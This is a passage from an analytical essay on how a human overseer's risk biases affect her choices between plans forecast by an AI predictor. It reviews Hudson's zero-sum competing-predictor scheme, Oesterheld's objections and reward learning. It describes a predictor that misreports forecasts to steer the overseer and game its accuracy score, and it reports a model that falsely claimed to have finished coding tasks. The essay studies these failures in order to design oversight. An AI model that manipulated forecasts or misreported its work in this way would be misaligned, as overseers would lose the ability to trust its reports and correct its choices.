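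People's misjudgements of rare losses would be hard to correct with a single formula. Cumulative prospect theory's 1992 estimates imply that a person gives a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of a loss about 72 times its proper weight. Someone who pays nothing for insurance against that loss may be giving the chance no weight at all. An adjustment designed for the first person would make the second even less careful.

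### Emotion and the number of people harmed

In 2001 Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee asked people to choose between $50 and a kiss from their favourite film star. When both were certain, 70% chose the money, but when each came with a 1% chance, 65% chose the kiss. Standard prospect theory can't explain the reversal, because it gives a 1% chance the same weight whatever the prize.

They found a similar pattern with harms. The median person would pay $7 to avoid a 1% chance of an electric shock and only $10 to avoid a 99% chance. To avoid the same chances of losing $20, the median person would pay $1 and $18. Sunstein (2002) takes this to show that probability matters relatively little once an outcome triggers emotion. He and Richard Zeckhauser also asked law students how much they would pay to remove a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. The risk was 1 in 1,000,000 for some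 students and 1 in 100,000 for others. This difference affected their answers less when the description emphasised how painful the cancer would be.

If the Predictor described patients dying in a hospital without power, the Overseer might therefore respond to a 1% chance of a blackout much as she would to a 0.1% chance. She could reject both versions of Plan B, even though the second carries a tenth of the risk. But she may have good reason to care about the patients, so removing the description could hide something she needs to know.

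People can also lose track of how many lives are at stake. In an experiment by Paul Slovic and colleagues, described in the 2002 review, one group valued airport safety equipment that would save 150 lives. Other groups valued equipment that would save a stated percentage of those 150 lives, between 85% and 98%. The groups given percentages above 90% valued the equipment more highly than the group told it would save all 150. The researchers suggested that a 98% success rate sounds so good that it inflates people's valuations.

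The experiment suggests that a percentage can obscure the scale of a harm. A plan that keeps the power on for 98% of 5 million customers leaves 100,000 without it, and the Overseer should see both figures. Comparing plans side by side would probably help too, since the people who made this mistake in the experiment had seen only one version. However, the experiment doesn't show how people would compare 150 deaths with 150,000.

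### Why people dread some rare events and ignore others

People seem to overreact to some small risks and dismiss others. One explanation is that they ignore any risk that seems too unlikely to worry about. Kunreuther and colleagues give the example of chemical companies that, before the 1984 Bhopal disaster, considered such an accident too improbable to need their attention. Once people notice a risk and are frightened by it, they may respond strongly however unlikely it is. A group with both kinds of people can look sensible on average even if nobody in it is weighing the probability.

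The setting affects how people respond. *Exaggerated Risk* compares decisions about buying insurance with equivalent gambles for money, and finds that people are more cautious about the same risk when it is presented as insurance. So an Overseer might be more cautious if the Predictor described Plan A as protection against a blackout than if it described Plan B as a gamble.

Experience often pushes people the other way. An Overseer who has approved Plan B 50 times has about a 60% chance of never having seen a blackout. If she receives warnings, most will have been false alarms. According to Qin, the US National Weather Service issues tornado warnings when the chance is 10% or higher. At exactly 10%, nine warnings in ten would be false alarms even if the forecasts were perfectly calibrated. Wharton (2020) gives the example of a coastal resident who has lived through several false tsunami alarms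 and may ignore a real one.

An Overseer can also draw the wrong lesson from success. Robert Meyer and Wesley Hutchinson studied people who could buy protection in an earthquake simulation. When the protection worked, people saw little damage, decided that earthquakes weren't very dangerous and spent too little on protection. When it didn't work, they concluded that they hadn't bought enough. An Overseer who has avoided blackouts by choosing Plan A might similarly decide that her caution was unnecessary.

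### Judging each choice on its own

People may refuse a risk when they face it once but accept it when it is repeated many times. In 1963 Paul Samuelson described offering a colleague a bet on a coin toss, in which the colleague would either win $200 or lose $100. The colleague refused, but said he would accept 100 such bets. The series would earn him $5,000 on average, with a chance of less than 1 in 2,000 that he would lose money overall.

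Samuelson proved that these answers are inconsistent if the colleague maximises expected utility and would refuse a single bet however much he had already won or lost. After 99 bets he would refuse the last one, so he should prefer 99 bets to 100. By the same reasoning he should prefer 98 to 99, and so on down, so he should prefer no bets to 100. Samuelson thought accepting the series was the mistake. But by Rabin's theorem, such refusals imply absurd caution about larger sums, so it is more natural to question the refusal of the single bet.

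Loss aversion can explain both answers if the colleague was bracketing narrowly, which means judging each decision on its own instead of as part of a series. Suppose he gives losses 2.25 times the weight of gains. One bet is worth

0.5 × 200 − 0.5 × 2.25 × 100 = −12.5,

so he refuses it. Two bets, judged by their total, are worth

0.25 × 400 + 0.5 × 100 − 0.25 × 2.25 × 200 = 37.5,

so he accepts them. His dislike of losses hasn't changed, but a win now cancels a loss before he counts it.

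Narrow bracketing can also lead people to choose a combination of options that is worse than another available combination, whatever their attitude to risk. Rabin and Weizsäcker (2009), in *Narrow Bracketing and Dominated Choices*, gave 53 people, mostly students, two decisions at once, with real money at stake. The first was between a sure gain of £2.40 and a 25% chance of gaining £10. The second was between a sure loss of £7.50 and a 75% chance of losing £10. Prospect theory predicts that people will take the sure gain and gamble on the loss, and 28% did both. This gave them a 25% chance of gaining £2.40 and a 75% chance of losing £7.60. Reversing both choices would have given them a 25% chance of gaining £2.50 and a 75% chance of losing £7.50.

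The second gamble is the first with £10 subtracted from each outcome, so it carries the same risk. These participants gave up 10p on average to avoid the risk when it involved gains, then took it on for no reward when it involved losses. Rabin and Weizsäcker prove that almost any narrow bracketer can make this kind of mistake. The only exceptions are people who would pay exactly the same amount to avoid a given risk no matter what fixed sum was added to all its outcomes.

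The problem was more common when the stakes were large but hypothetical. In a survey of the US public, 66% chose the dominated combination when the researchers replaced each pound with $100. Education made no significant difference. The researchers estimated that about 89% of people bracket narrowly, although their model assumed everyone had the same attitude to gains and losses. An institution could make the same mistake by giving the two decisions to different overseers, even if each chose sensibly.

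Professional experience doesn't necessarily help. Haigh and List (2005), in *Do Professional Traders Exhibit Myopic Loss Aversion?*, recruited 54 people from the trading floor of the Chicago Board of Trade and 64 students. In each of nine rounds, participants could bet up to 100 units. They had a one-third chance of gaining 2.5 times their bet and a two-thirds chance of losing it, so each unit bet gained a sixth of a unit on average. Some participants chose a bet and saw the result every round. Others set one bet for three rounds at a time and saw only the combined result.

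In Haigh and List's experiment, the traders bet about 45 units when they decided round by round and 75 when they decided three rounds at a time. The students bet about 51 and 62.5. A single round loses money two times in three, but a block of three does so only about 30% of the time, so someone who dislikes losses will find the block more attractive. Haigh and List had expected the traders to be less affected than the students. *Myopic Loss Aversion* describes a later field experiment that also found the effect among professional traders. Expertise may protect against one error and not another, since Haigh and List also found that traders did better than students on Allais problems.

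### Using Plan B a hundred times

Consider again the Overseer who faces 100 choices between Plan A and Plan B, with independent blackouts. The chance of at least one blackout if she always chooses Plan B is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.634.

Each blackout lowers Plan B's total by 600. The total to beat is Plan A's 8,000.

| Blackouts | Probability | Total from Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36.6% | 10,000 |
| 1 | 37.0% | 9,400 |
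| 2 | 18.5% | 8,800 |
| 3 | 6.1% | 8,200 |
| 4 or more | 1.8% | 7,600 or less |

Plan B therefore beats Plan A about 98% of the time. An Overseer told of a 63% chance of a blackout may think the policy reckless, while one told of a 98% chance of doing better may think it obviously right. Both figures are correct, but if the losses can be added up, the 98% figure is more useful for choosing between the plans.

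The calculation fails if one cause can affect every use at once. Suppose all 100 sites run the same software, and a 1% chance of a fault in it is the only source of blackouts. Plan B then gives 10,000 with probability 0.99 and −50,000 with probability 0.01. The average is still 9,400, but the Overseer now faces one gamble 100 times as large. Even if a shared fault accounted for only a tenth of the risk, she would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing 50,000. With independent blackouts, the chance of any overall loss is practically zero. Narrow bracketers are likely to miss this difference because they ignore how gambles are related.

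The Predictor's own errors can be a shared cause, because one mistake can affect every forecast. Repeating the choice averages out bad luck but not a mistake of this kind. If the true chance of a blackout is 0.04 every time, Plan B gives 7,600 on average over the series, and its chance of beating Plan A falls from 98% to 43%.

The sum also misleads if a disaster can't be undone. Suppose the first blackout destroys the grid, so that the company loses 500 and gets nothing from any later use. The project has only a 37% chance of surviving 100 uses of Plan B. Each use is worth 94 if the grid is still standing, so the expected total is

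94 × (1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … + 0.99⁹⁹) = 5,959.

This is far below Plan A's 8,000, even for an Overseer who doesn't particularly dislike risk. She would do best to choose Plan A for the first 83 uses and Plan B for the last 17, when a blackout would destroy less future benefit. A policy that works for repairable losses can therefore be wrong if the losses are permanent, even when their probability and immediate size are the same.

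### Showing people the whole series

People tend to underestimate how risk builds up over time. Harriet Shaklee and Baruch Fischhoff found this in 1990 when they asked people about the chance of pregnancy over several years of using a contraceptive. A homeowner who faces a 1% chance of a flood each year has a 26% chance of at least one flood over 30 years, but may think only about the coming year.

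One remedy is to tell the overseer the accumulated risk. Kunreuther and colleagues report that managers take earthquakes more seriously if they hear that a plant has a 1 in 5 chance of one over 25 years than if they hear that the annual chance is 1 in 100. People are also more likely to wear seat belts if they hear that the chance of a serious accident is one-third over 50 years of driving than if they hear that it is 0.00001 on each trip.

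Shereen Chaudhry, Michael Hand and Howard Kunreuther tested whether this effect lasts. In each of 15 rounds of their first experiment, 1,076 people chose between paying $0.45 and taking a 1% chance of losing $45. The researchers paid out on a few participants' decisions. Some participants read that the chance of a loss was 1% per round, and others read that the chance of at least one loss was 26% over 30 rounds. Those who saw the 30-round figure were 11.7 percentage points more likely to pay the $0.45 at the start. In a second experiment, which had 2,076 participants and was about flood insurance, the difference was 15.2 points. In both experiments the effect persisted over the 15 rounds, even after people saw a loss.

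This shows that the figure made people more cautious, but not that it made them choose better, because the $0.45 was exactly the average loss from the gamble and so neither option was better on average. In another experiment, some participants faced a price nearly three times the average loss, and there was no sign that the 30-year figure affected them less. A designer can also influence the decision by choosing the period. Chicago Booth suggests that for an annual flood risk of 0.1%, insurers might need to describe an 18% chance over 200 years, which is much longer than anyone will own the house.

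Showing the possible totals is a better test of a repeated plan because it includes the benefits. In 1999, Shlomo Benartzi and Richard Thaler found that people were more willing to accept a repeated gamble that made money on average when they saw a chart of its possible totals than when they read that they would play it many times. A later replication with 144 people added gambles that lost money on average. For these, seeing the totals made most people reject the gamble and accept a smaller sure loss. In both cases, the charts moved people towards the better average result. A second experiment indicated that drawing attention to the number of plays wasn't enough and that people needed to see the outcomes added up.

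However, most of the charts in the replication left out totals with a probability below 1%. If the Predictor did the same, its chart for 100 uses of Plan B would omit a 1 in 1,000 chance that a shared fault would cost 50,000. A separate box could show this risk, but only if the Predictor had modelled the shared fault.

Combining different decisions can also help. When Rabin and Weizsäcker showed people the four possible combinations of their two choices, the share who picked the dominated combination fell from 28% to zero in the laboratory and from 66% to 6% in the survey. But in another survey example, 29% still picked a dominated one, and the researchers had no good explanation. An Overseer with dozens of pending plans could not list every combination, since ten choices between two options already produce 1,024.

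An institution could instead fix a policy in advance, such as using Plan B whenever the forecast is 0.01 or lower. The closest evidence comes from the traders and students who set one bet for three rounds. They bet more on a gamble that was profitable on average, but they also saw their results less often, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of committing in advance. Its losses were also small and frequent, and the odds were known.

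A policy for rare disasters would need a way to detect that the odds were wrong. For example, the institution could suspend Plan B if two blackouts occurred in the first 20 uses, which would happen less than 2% of the time if the Predictor's estimate of 0.01 were correct. But if the true chance were 0.04, this rule would catch the error only about 19% of the time.

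## Whether the overseer should judge distributions, single outcomes or a stated utility function

So far the Overseer has had to compare whole distributions. An institution could instead ask her to rate single outcomes, such as a blackout of a given size, and have a machine weigh her ratings by the outcomes' probabilities. Or it could ask her to state her values in advance as a utility function and let the machine pick the plan. This choice also changes what the Predictor can gain by misreporting.

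### Why an accurate Predictor might misreport

A forecast can change the outcome it describes. Hudson (2025), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, gives the example of an intensive care unit that offers extra care to patients whose predicted chance of dying is above 70%. Some patients have a 90% chance of dying without the extra care and a 20% chance with it. If the Predictor forecasts 90%, they get the care and the forecast is 70 points too high. The most accurate forecast it can give is 70%, because the patients then go without the care and the forecast is only 20 points too low.

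Conditional prediction is meant to avoid this. The Predictor makes a separate forecast for each action, so here it would report the chance of dying with the extra care and the chance without it. Each forecast takes the unit's response as given, so it can't affect its own accuracy by changing that response. The Overseer likewise receives separate conditional forecasts for Plan A and Plan B.

The unit can only check the forecast for the action it takes. Suppose it rewards the Predictor with the log score, the natural logarithm of the probability the Predictor gave to what happened. For any one action, the Predictor gets the best average score by reporting what it believes. But even an honest forecast gets a higher average score when the outcome is easier to predict.

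| True chances of two outcomes | Average log score of an honest forecast |
|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | −0.69 |
| 80% and 20% | −0.50 |
| 90% and 10% | −0.33 |
| 99% and 1% | −0.06 |
| 100% and 0% | 0 |

If the Predictor is honest about the patients, the unit gives them the extra care and the Predictor scores −0.50 on average. If it falsely claims the care would raise their chance of dying above 90%, the unit withholds the care, and the Predictor scores −0.33 for correctly forecasting a 90% chance of death. Nobody discovers the lie, because the patients never receive the care that would have shown its effect.

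A Predictor could mislead the Overseer in the same way. If it honestly reports a 0.01 chance of a blackout, she takes the report at face value and chooses Plan B, and the Predictor scores −0.06. If it reports 0.05, Plan B looks worth only 70, so she chooses Plan A, whose outcome is certain, and the Predictor scores 0. Here the lie leads her to the cautious plan, but the Predictor would score just as well if she chose a plan that was certain to cause a blackout.

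Developers mostly train AI systems on past data, where a forecast can't affect anything. Hudson lists several ways the behaviour could arise anyway. For example, a system might search for the forecast with the highest expected score, or competition between companies might favour systems that make the world easier to predict.

### What a single Predictor will reveal

In 2010 Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm proved that a scoring rule cannot give a single Predictor the right incentives if the rule treats all outcomes alike, as the log score does, and the decision-maker always takes the action that looks best.

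The overseer could instead choose partly at random. According to *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, a decision-maker must give every action some chance of being chosen to give experts a strict incentive to be honest about all of them. Hudson objects that people often can't commit to taking a terrible action whenever a random number generator picks it. Making the chance tiny doesn't help much in training, since an action with a one-in-a-million chance would come up about once in a million decisions.

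The Overseer could also pay the Predictor according to how well things turn out. *Decision Scoring Rules*, by Oesterheld and Conitzer, shows that every payment rule that works for a single expert amounts to giving or selling the expert shares in the project. Suppose each share pays £1 for every unit of utility that the chosen plan yields, and the first share costs £1, the second £2, and so on. A Predictor that expects Plan B to yield 94 units would recommend it and buy 94 shares, for an expected profit of £4,371. Recommending Plan A would bring an expected profit of £3,160. If the Overseer rated a blackout at −3,000, Plan B would be worth only 69 to her, and the Predictor would make more by recommending Plan A.

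The number of shares shows the plan's expected utility but not the 0.01 chance of a blackout, because the Predictor would buy just as many shares in a plan that yielded 94 for certain. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove more generally that someone who wants the action with the highest expected utility can't also give the expert a strict incentive to report the variance, or the chance of a particular outcome, without distorting the recommendation.

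In their example, the best action leads to any of ten outcomes with equal probability, while a bad action always leads to the same bad outcome. Under the Brier score, another common measure of accuracy, an honest forecast earns 0.1 on average for the best action and 1 for the bad one, so an expert paid for accuracy would recommend the bad action. With several experts, the institution also has to stop any of them from betting against the project, because an expert who profits from its failure has a reason to give bad advice.

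### Two Predictors in competition

Hudson's solution uses two Predictors and gives each its own accuracy score minus the other's, which makes the competition zero-sum. If both know the true probabilities and report them, both score 0 whichever plan the Overseer takes. A more predictable outcome benefits neither, because it would raise both accuracy scores equally.

The Overseer also needs a rule for when the Predictors disagree. In Hudson's main version, she believes whichever forecast makes a plan look better. Suppose one Predictor exaggerates the chance of a blackout under Plan B, giving 0.05 while the other gives 0.01. The Overseer believes the 0.01 and takes Plan B, and the exaggerator loses about 0.025 on average to its rival. If both exaggerate, she takes Plan A and they tie, but then either could win by switching back to 0.01. A Predictor that makes a bad plan look good also loses,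 because the Overseer takes that plan and the honest rival forecasts it better.

Believing the worse forecast wouldn't work as well, because either Predictor could then block the best plan by predicting disaster, and nobody would ever test the prediction.

Hudson proves that in any equilibrium, where neither Predictor can gain by changing its own report, the Overseer chooses the plan she would prefer if she knew the true probabilities. Forecasts for the plans she rejects may be inaccurate, but not wildly so, because a rival could profit from a better forecast that got the plan chosen. Hudson also proves that, if the scoring rule treats outcomes alike, only this kind of competition achieves the result. AI systems are therefore unlikely to acquire these incentives by accident.

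An Overseer may not want to ignore the more pessimistic forecast. With two Predictors, she can average their forecasts instead, provided her preferences satisfy the independence axiom. An Overseer who follows risk-weighted expected utility may violate that axiom, so the proof doesn't apply to her. She could still believe one Predictor chosen at random, which Hudson shows is enough.

The scheme could also reduce her work. To search a million plans, she could divide them in half, compare forecasts of what would happen if she continued with each half, and repeat with the half she prefers. She would need about 20 comparisons.

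This assumes that both Predictors know the true probabilities. If one is bad at forecasting a certain kind of plan, the other does best when the Overseer chooses that kind, so it has an incentive to make such plans look attractive. Hudson leaves this problem for further work.

Hudson tested the idea in a small simulation with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A randomly generated neural network set the true probabilities, and a simulated decision-maker favoured actions with higher expected utility. Hudson designed the training so that the Predictor could gain by influencing the choice. A Predictor trained alone became more accurate about the actions the decision-maker took but less accurate across all actions, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving early. Predictors trained in competition had neither problem.

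In a second experiment, competition also reduced manipulation by a Predictor that had already learned to manipulate. When the competing forecasts differed slightly, competition reduced manipulation faster than simply removing the incentive to manipulate.

The experiments support the claim that competition can keep forecasts honest. They can't show whether a person would use honest forecasts well, because the simulated decision-maker calculated expected utilities exactly. Hudson acknowledges that honest predictions leave "the onus on us to use that information wisely".

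### Hudson and Oesterheld's disagreement

Hudson and Johannes Treutlein had described an early version of the scheme in an online post, and Caspar Oesterheld questioned in the comments whether it was better than a simpler arrangement. One Predictor would recommend an action and receive a reward proportional to the resulting utility. A second would forecast that action's outcome and receive a reward for accuracy. Both would have reason to be honest, even if they disagreed about the probabilities.

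Hudson replied that the zero-sum scheme doesn't require anyone to specify the decision-maker's utility function. If people could specify it properly, they could skip the forecasts and train an AI system to maximise it. Hudson also thought it much safer for a person to choose after looking at the distributions than to let a stated utility function determine the choice. A machine that strongly optimises for what the function rewards may cause harms that the function leaves out. For instance, if the function counted savings and repair costs but not hospital patients, the machine could choose a plan that cut off the hospitals. A person who saw the harm to patients in the forecast would probably object.

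Oesterheld answered that paying by results doesn't require a utility function in advance either. The Overseer only has to say afterwards how good the outcome was. She could also choose from distributions reported by a single Predictor and pay it under a suitable rule. So even if it is safer for a person to choose, this doesn't favour the zero-sum scheme.

He also doubted that it is safer. Distributions over realistic outcomes are enormous, and a Predictor whose success depends on her approval has an incentive to find actions whose distributions look good, whether or not they are good. Less importantly, he thought, people are systematically irrational about risk in ways a system could exploit. He expected people to judge single outcomes much better than distributions. Hudson had set aside the problem that a forecast might conceal something the Predictor knows, and Oesterheld acknowledged that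 his own objection might be the same problem.

After talking to Treutlein, Oesterheld saw that Hudson and Treutlein's zero-sum scheme has a clear advantage over his own. It works for anyone who can rank distributions consistently, whereas his works only for someone who wants to maximise expected utility. An Overseer with the strong caution that Buchak's theory allows could therefore use the zero-sum scheme. Oesterheld didn't consider this very important, because he found expected utility much more plausible than the alternatives.

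He also pointed out an exception in which the decision-maker's ranking is strictly convex, meaning that she values a coin toss between two different distributions below the average of their separate values. A single Predictor can then have strict incentives to report the whole distribution. He couldn't think why anyone would have such a ranking, but risk-weighted expected utility can produce one. An Overseer whose risk function is r(p) = p⁴ values an even chance of 100 or nothing at about 6, below the average of 50.

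For this Overseer, the payment rule that Oesterheld described would give a Predictor that recommended Plan B and reported the 0.01 about 99.6 if the benefit arrived, and charge it about 2,229 if there was a blackout. Its average payment would be

0.99 × 99.6 − 0.01 × 2,229 = 76.4,

which is exactly how much she values the plan. It would earn 80 by recommending Plan A, so it would recommend the plan she prefers. To write this rule, though, the institution would need to know her utilities and her risk function in advance. The zero-sum scheme lets her keep both in her head.

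But the Overseer does have to be consistent, because Hudson's proofs assume that she has a complete and transitive ranking of distributions. Oesterheld noted that if adding or changing an option she won't take can alter her choice between the others, a Predictor might be able to steer her by slightly misreporting that option. It would have no strict incentive either way. The evidence that people reverse their choices when the reference point changes is therefore awkward for Hudson's position. If the Overseer has no stable favourite, the theorem doesn't determine which plan she should end up with.

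### How much there is to judge

Oesterheld's point about size applies even if the Overseer has an ordinary attitude to risk. Suppose she cares about whether each of 20 hospitals keeps its power. There are 2²⁰ possible outcomes, so a full distribution needs 1,048,575 separate probabilities. If she read one a second without stopping, she would need about 12 days to read the distribution for a single plan.

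The Predictor could summarise the distribution with one probability per hospital, but this could hide the most important risk. Suppose each of 20 hospitals has a 1% chance of losing power. The chance that all 20 fail together is effectively zero if the failures are independent, but it could be 1% if they depend on one control system. The Overseer couldn't tell these two plans apart, because the 20 probabilities are the same in both. Someone has to decide which combinations of failures to show her, and that choice can influence her as much as the design of a chart.

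A single outcome takes far less space to describe, because the Predictor only has to list which hospitals lost power. The Overseer can imagine that outcome and say how bad it would be without considering how likely it is. Real outcomes have many more than 20 features, but each extra yes-or-no feature adds one item to the description of an outcome while doubling the number of outcomes in the distribution.

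This advantage shrinks if she has to rate every outcome in advance. A complete utility function for the 20 hospitals would need over a million numbers as well. Giving each hospital a fixed penalty and adding them up would take only 20 numbers, but it would miss how the losses combine. Losing one hospital may be tolerable because ambulances can take patients to the next, while losing all 20 may be much more than 20 times as bad. Hudson worries about this kind of omission.

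The overseer can avoid the problem by rating only the outcomes that occur, since each decision has just one. She could also rate a sample of forecast outcomes before choosing, and any severe ones the sample missed. A machine would then have to predict her ratings of the rest, and it could be wrong about outcomes unlike any she had seen.

### Choosing the plan that looks best

Mistakes in judgement do more damage when the Overseer has many plans to choose from. Suppose every plan is really worth 75, but she overestimates some and underestimates others. She will tend to pick one she overestimated. The table assumes that her errors are independent and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10.

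| Number of plans | Average overestimate of the best-looking plan, in standard deviations | How much it seems to be worth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 75 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 90 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 107 |

Plan A is certain to be worth 80, so she should choose it over all the alternatives. But even with ten alternatives, there is about a 97% chance that at least one will look better to her. This can happen even when every forecast is honest and nobody is trying to fool her. The zero-sum scheme doesn't prevent it, because it gives her the plan she likes best after seeing accurate forecasts, and she may misjudge those forecasts.

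Choosing from many plans can still be worthwhile if they differ in quality. Suppose the true values of 100 plans have a standard deviation of 10. If the overseer's errors have a standard deviation of 20, the plan she picks will be about 11 better than the average plan. If she can reduce that standard deviation to 5, it will be about 22 better. Oesterheld's case is therefore strong if people judge outcomes much more accurately than distributions, and if a machine can combine their ratings without adding large errors of its own.

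Risk biases make the selection worse because they don't cancel out. Averaging two Overseers' judgements would reduce the effect of random mistakes, which differ between them. But if both neglect small chances of disaster, the average will too, and the plan they like best may be one that is dangerous because of such a chance. A stated utility function has a similar weakness. It gives the same plan the same score every time, but if it omits a harm, it does so for all 1,000 plans, and the highest-scoring plan may be one that saves money by causing that harm.

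*Automated alignment is harder than you think* describes the same process in AI systems that do safety research. Training on human feedback rewards such a system for work that looks correct to human judges. The remaining errors will tend to be those the judges are least likely to notice, and further training could make them harder to spot. The paper supports this with an argument but no measurements, and the argument applies to any judgement that people make badly. If the Overseer were prone to misjudging single outcomes, training on her ratings of them would have the same effect.

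### Problems with judging outcomes

People find it hard to separate the quality of a decision from its result. In 1988 Jonathan Baron and John Hershey gave students descriptions of medical decisions and gambles. In one, a physician went ahead with a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and lengthen his life expectancy but killed 8% of patients. The students rated the physician's thinking as better if the man lived than if he died, even though the physician knew the same facts in both cases. Those who were asked agreed that the result shouldn't affect their rating. Baron and Hershey called this outcome bias.

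An Overseer with this bias would praise Plan B after 99 of 100 uses and condemn it after the other one. But paying by results only requires her to rate the outcome, not the decision. If her ratings are accurate, the average payment will match the plan's expected utility. The bias becomes harmful if she confuses the two, for example by rating a fortunate outcome higher because the plan now seems wise, or by dismissing an honest Predictor after one blackout.

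Rare disasters cause more difficulty. Suppose a version of Plan B has a 5% chance of a blackout, which makes it worth 70. There is a 60% chance that ten uses will pass without a blackout, making it seem better than Plan A. Its results vary so much that the institution would need nearly 700 uses before the average was reliably below 80 (by about two standard errors). Rewarding accuracy has a similar problem, since by the same standard it would take about 300 uses to show that a forecast of 0.01 was worse than one of 0.05. But an Overseer with a correct forecast could reject the plan before anyone used it.

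Some harms are impossible to score, because a disaster may kill the people who would have rated it, or its effects may take decades to appear. Hudson adds that paying by results can fail if the outcome changes the decision-maker's values or her ability to report them. The institution may also be unable to collect what a Predictor owes after a disaster. Suppose the institution pays the Predictor one pound for every unit of benefit, but collects nothing when there is a blackout. Plan B would then earn the Predictor 99 on average. A reckless plan that yields 150 with probability 0.7 and loses 500 with probability 0.3 would earn it 105, so the Predictor would recommend the reckless plan even though that plan is worth −45 on average.

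For an AI system, the payment is a reward in training, so developers could make it as negative as they liked. They would still need examples of the disaster, or of something close enough to it, for the penalty to have any effect. Forecasts have an advantage here because the Overseer can reject the risk of a disaster that has never happened, but she has to trust a probability that nobody has been able to check.

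People may also judge single outcomes poorly when an AI system produced them. In the experiment by Shi and colleagues, raters who saw Sonnet's answers and rationales did worse on the questions that Sonnet got wrong. In another experiment, presented at an AI conference in January 2026, participants who knew that a model was usually but not always right grew more confident in its answers after researching online, even when the answers were wrong. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed impossible coding tasks in 29% of samples. Someone who rated that work by reading the model's summary could easily score a failure as a success.

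These findings weaken Oesterheld's claim less than they might seem to. An Overseer who compares distributions has the same difficulty judging how good or bad the outcomes are, and must also weigh their probabilities. The findings are still a reason not to rely on ratings of outcomes alone, particularly when the outcome is work she can't check.

### Dividing the judgement

An institution could give the Overseer more than one of these jobs. It could ask her to rate the main outcomes before she learns which plans they belong to, and to choose a risk function by considering simple gambles. Two competing Predictors could supply the probabilities, and a machine could then rank the plans. Because the machine would apply the same rule every time, its ranking would have the consistency Hudson's scheme requires. The rule could be expected utility or something more cautious, since the scheme works with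 either.

She should still see the distribution for the winning plan, because she might notice a harm that nobody had asked her to rate. But if she could overrule the machine, her misjudgements of small probabilities would affect the decision again, and the Predictors would again have to anticipate an inconsistent judge. The institution could instead let her pause the plan to name an outcome that is missing or wrongly rated, and then rank all the plans again. For example, she might pause Plan B because a blackout would cut off a hospital. If she then changed her rating of a blackout from −500 to −3,000, Plan A would win. If she still disliked the plan but couldn't name such an outcome, the institution would have to ask whether she wanted to change her risk function, and apply any new one to every plan.

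## Whether a learning system can separate values from risk biases

An institution could have a machine infer the Overseer's values from her past choices instead of asking her to rate outcomes. Researchers call this reward learning, and developers already use it to train robots and language models. People compare two outputs, and a program looks for the scores that best explain their answers. But the machine's only data is the Overseer's choice between Plan A and Plan B, which depends both on how much she minds a blackout and on how she treats a 1% chance of one.

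### What a choice of Plan A implies

Suppose the learner assumes that the Overseer maximises expected utility and values the two benefits at 80 and 100. When she chooses Plan A, it looks for a blackout utility u that would explain her choice:

80 > 0.99 × 100 + 0.01 × u, so u < −1,900.

The learner must conclude that the overseer counts a loss of 500 as a loss of more than 1,900. This is correct if she dreads bankruptcy and values a blackout at −3,000. But if she takes the loss at face value and gives the 1% chance about four times its proper weight, the learner has recorded her attitude to risk as a value.

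The mistake is harmless when the learner only predicts choices between these two plans, but it matters when outcomes are certain. Suppose an old cable is certain to fail and cause a blackout that costs 500, and replacing it would cost 1,000. An Overseer who values losses at their actual amount would let the cable fail. The learner would replace the cable because it would pay up to 1,900 to prevent the blackout.

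Most learners allow for mistakes by assuming that people usually, but not always, choose the better option. A common formula for the chance that she chooses A is

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β[V(A) − V(B)])),

where V is the value of each plan and β measures how reliably she picks the better one. If β is 0.1 and she takes the figures at face value, she should choose Plan A about 20% of the time. If she actually chooses it 90% of the time, the learner can explain this only by lowering Plan B's value to 58, which requires a blackout utility of about −4,100. Allowing for random mistakes doesn't help when the mistakes all go in the same direction. The more consistently she overweights the risk, the worse the learner thinks she finds a blackout.

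Varied choices can reveal the problem. Suppose she values the loss at its stated amount but follows Buchak's risk-weighted rule with an exponent of 4. A researcher replaces Plan A with various sure amounts and, for each one, finds the chance of a blackout that makes her indifferent between that amount and Plan B.

| Sure amount | Chance of a blackout at which she is indifferent | Blackout utility that expected utility implies |
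|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0.8% | −2,270 |
| 0 | 4.5% | −2,140 |
| −200 | 15.9% | −1,790 |
| −400 | 36.1% | −1,280 |

If she maximised expected utility, the last column would have the same number in every row. A learning system that allows for other decision rules could detect the drift across rows and search for a risk function that explains it. A system that allows only for expected utility would fit a single compromise value, perhaps near −1,900, and treat the drift as noise.

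### Learners that allow for a risk attitude

Researchers in robotics took up this problem early, because people who work beside robots face physical risks. In 2020 Kwon and colleagues applied prospect theory to robots that collaborate with people. *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* (Tung, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a learner that allows for prospect theory infers people's goals more accurately than one that assumes expected utility.

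Their simulated robot moved among pedestrians and could take seven actions, such as slowing down or turning left. The researchers simulated each action 50 times to get a distribution of outcomes, and described each outcome by five features, including the distance from pedestrians and the number of collisions. Simulated teachers then compared pairs of actions. One maximised expected utility, another followed cumulative prospect theory with Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 estimates, and a third had stronger distortions, including a loss-aversion multiplier of 3.

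Both learners used the formula for noisy choices given above. One calculated V as expected utility and estimated only how much the teacher cared about each feature. The other calculated V using prospect theory and also had to estimate the teacher's distortions.

When the teachers followed prospect theory, the learner that allowed for it had much lower regret, meaning that it lost less value when it chose differently from the teacher in new scenes. Its regret fell steadily as it saw more comparisons, while the expected utility learner's stayed higher. But when the teacher maximised expected utility, the expected utility learner did better. The prospect theory learner had more numbers to estimate from the same data, so it could find distortions that weren't there. An institution that wrongly suspects its Overseer of bias would therefore also have higher regret.

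No human subjects took part, and Tung and colleagues describe their results as preliminary. The prospect theory learner also had an advantage it wouldn't have with people, because it used the same formula that generated the teacher's choices. Bernheim and Sprenger's experiments suggest that people don't weight ranked outcomes as that formula requires.

Even the teacher based on the 1992 estimates may not have behaved like the average student in 1992, because the simulation put those estimates into a different weighting formula, proposed by the economist Drazen Prelec. With the 1992 estimate for losses, Prelec's formula gives a 1% chance of a loss a weight of 0.057, compared with 0.040 under the original formula. The regret scores measure the quality of the learner's actions, so they don't directly show whether it separated the teacher's values from the distortions.

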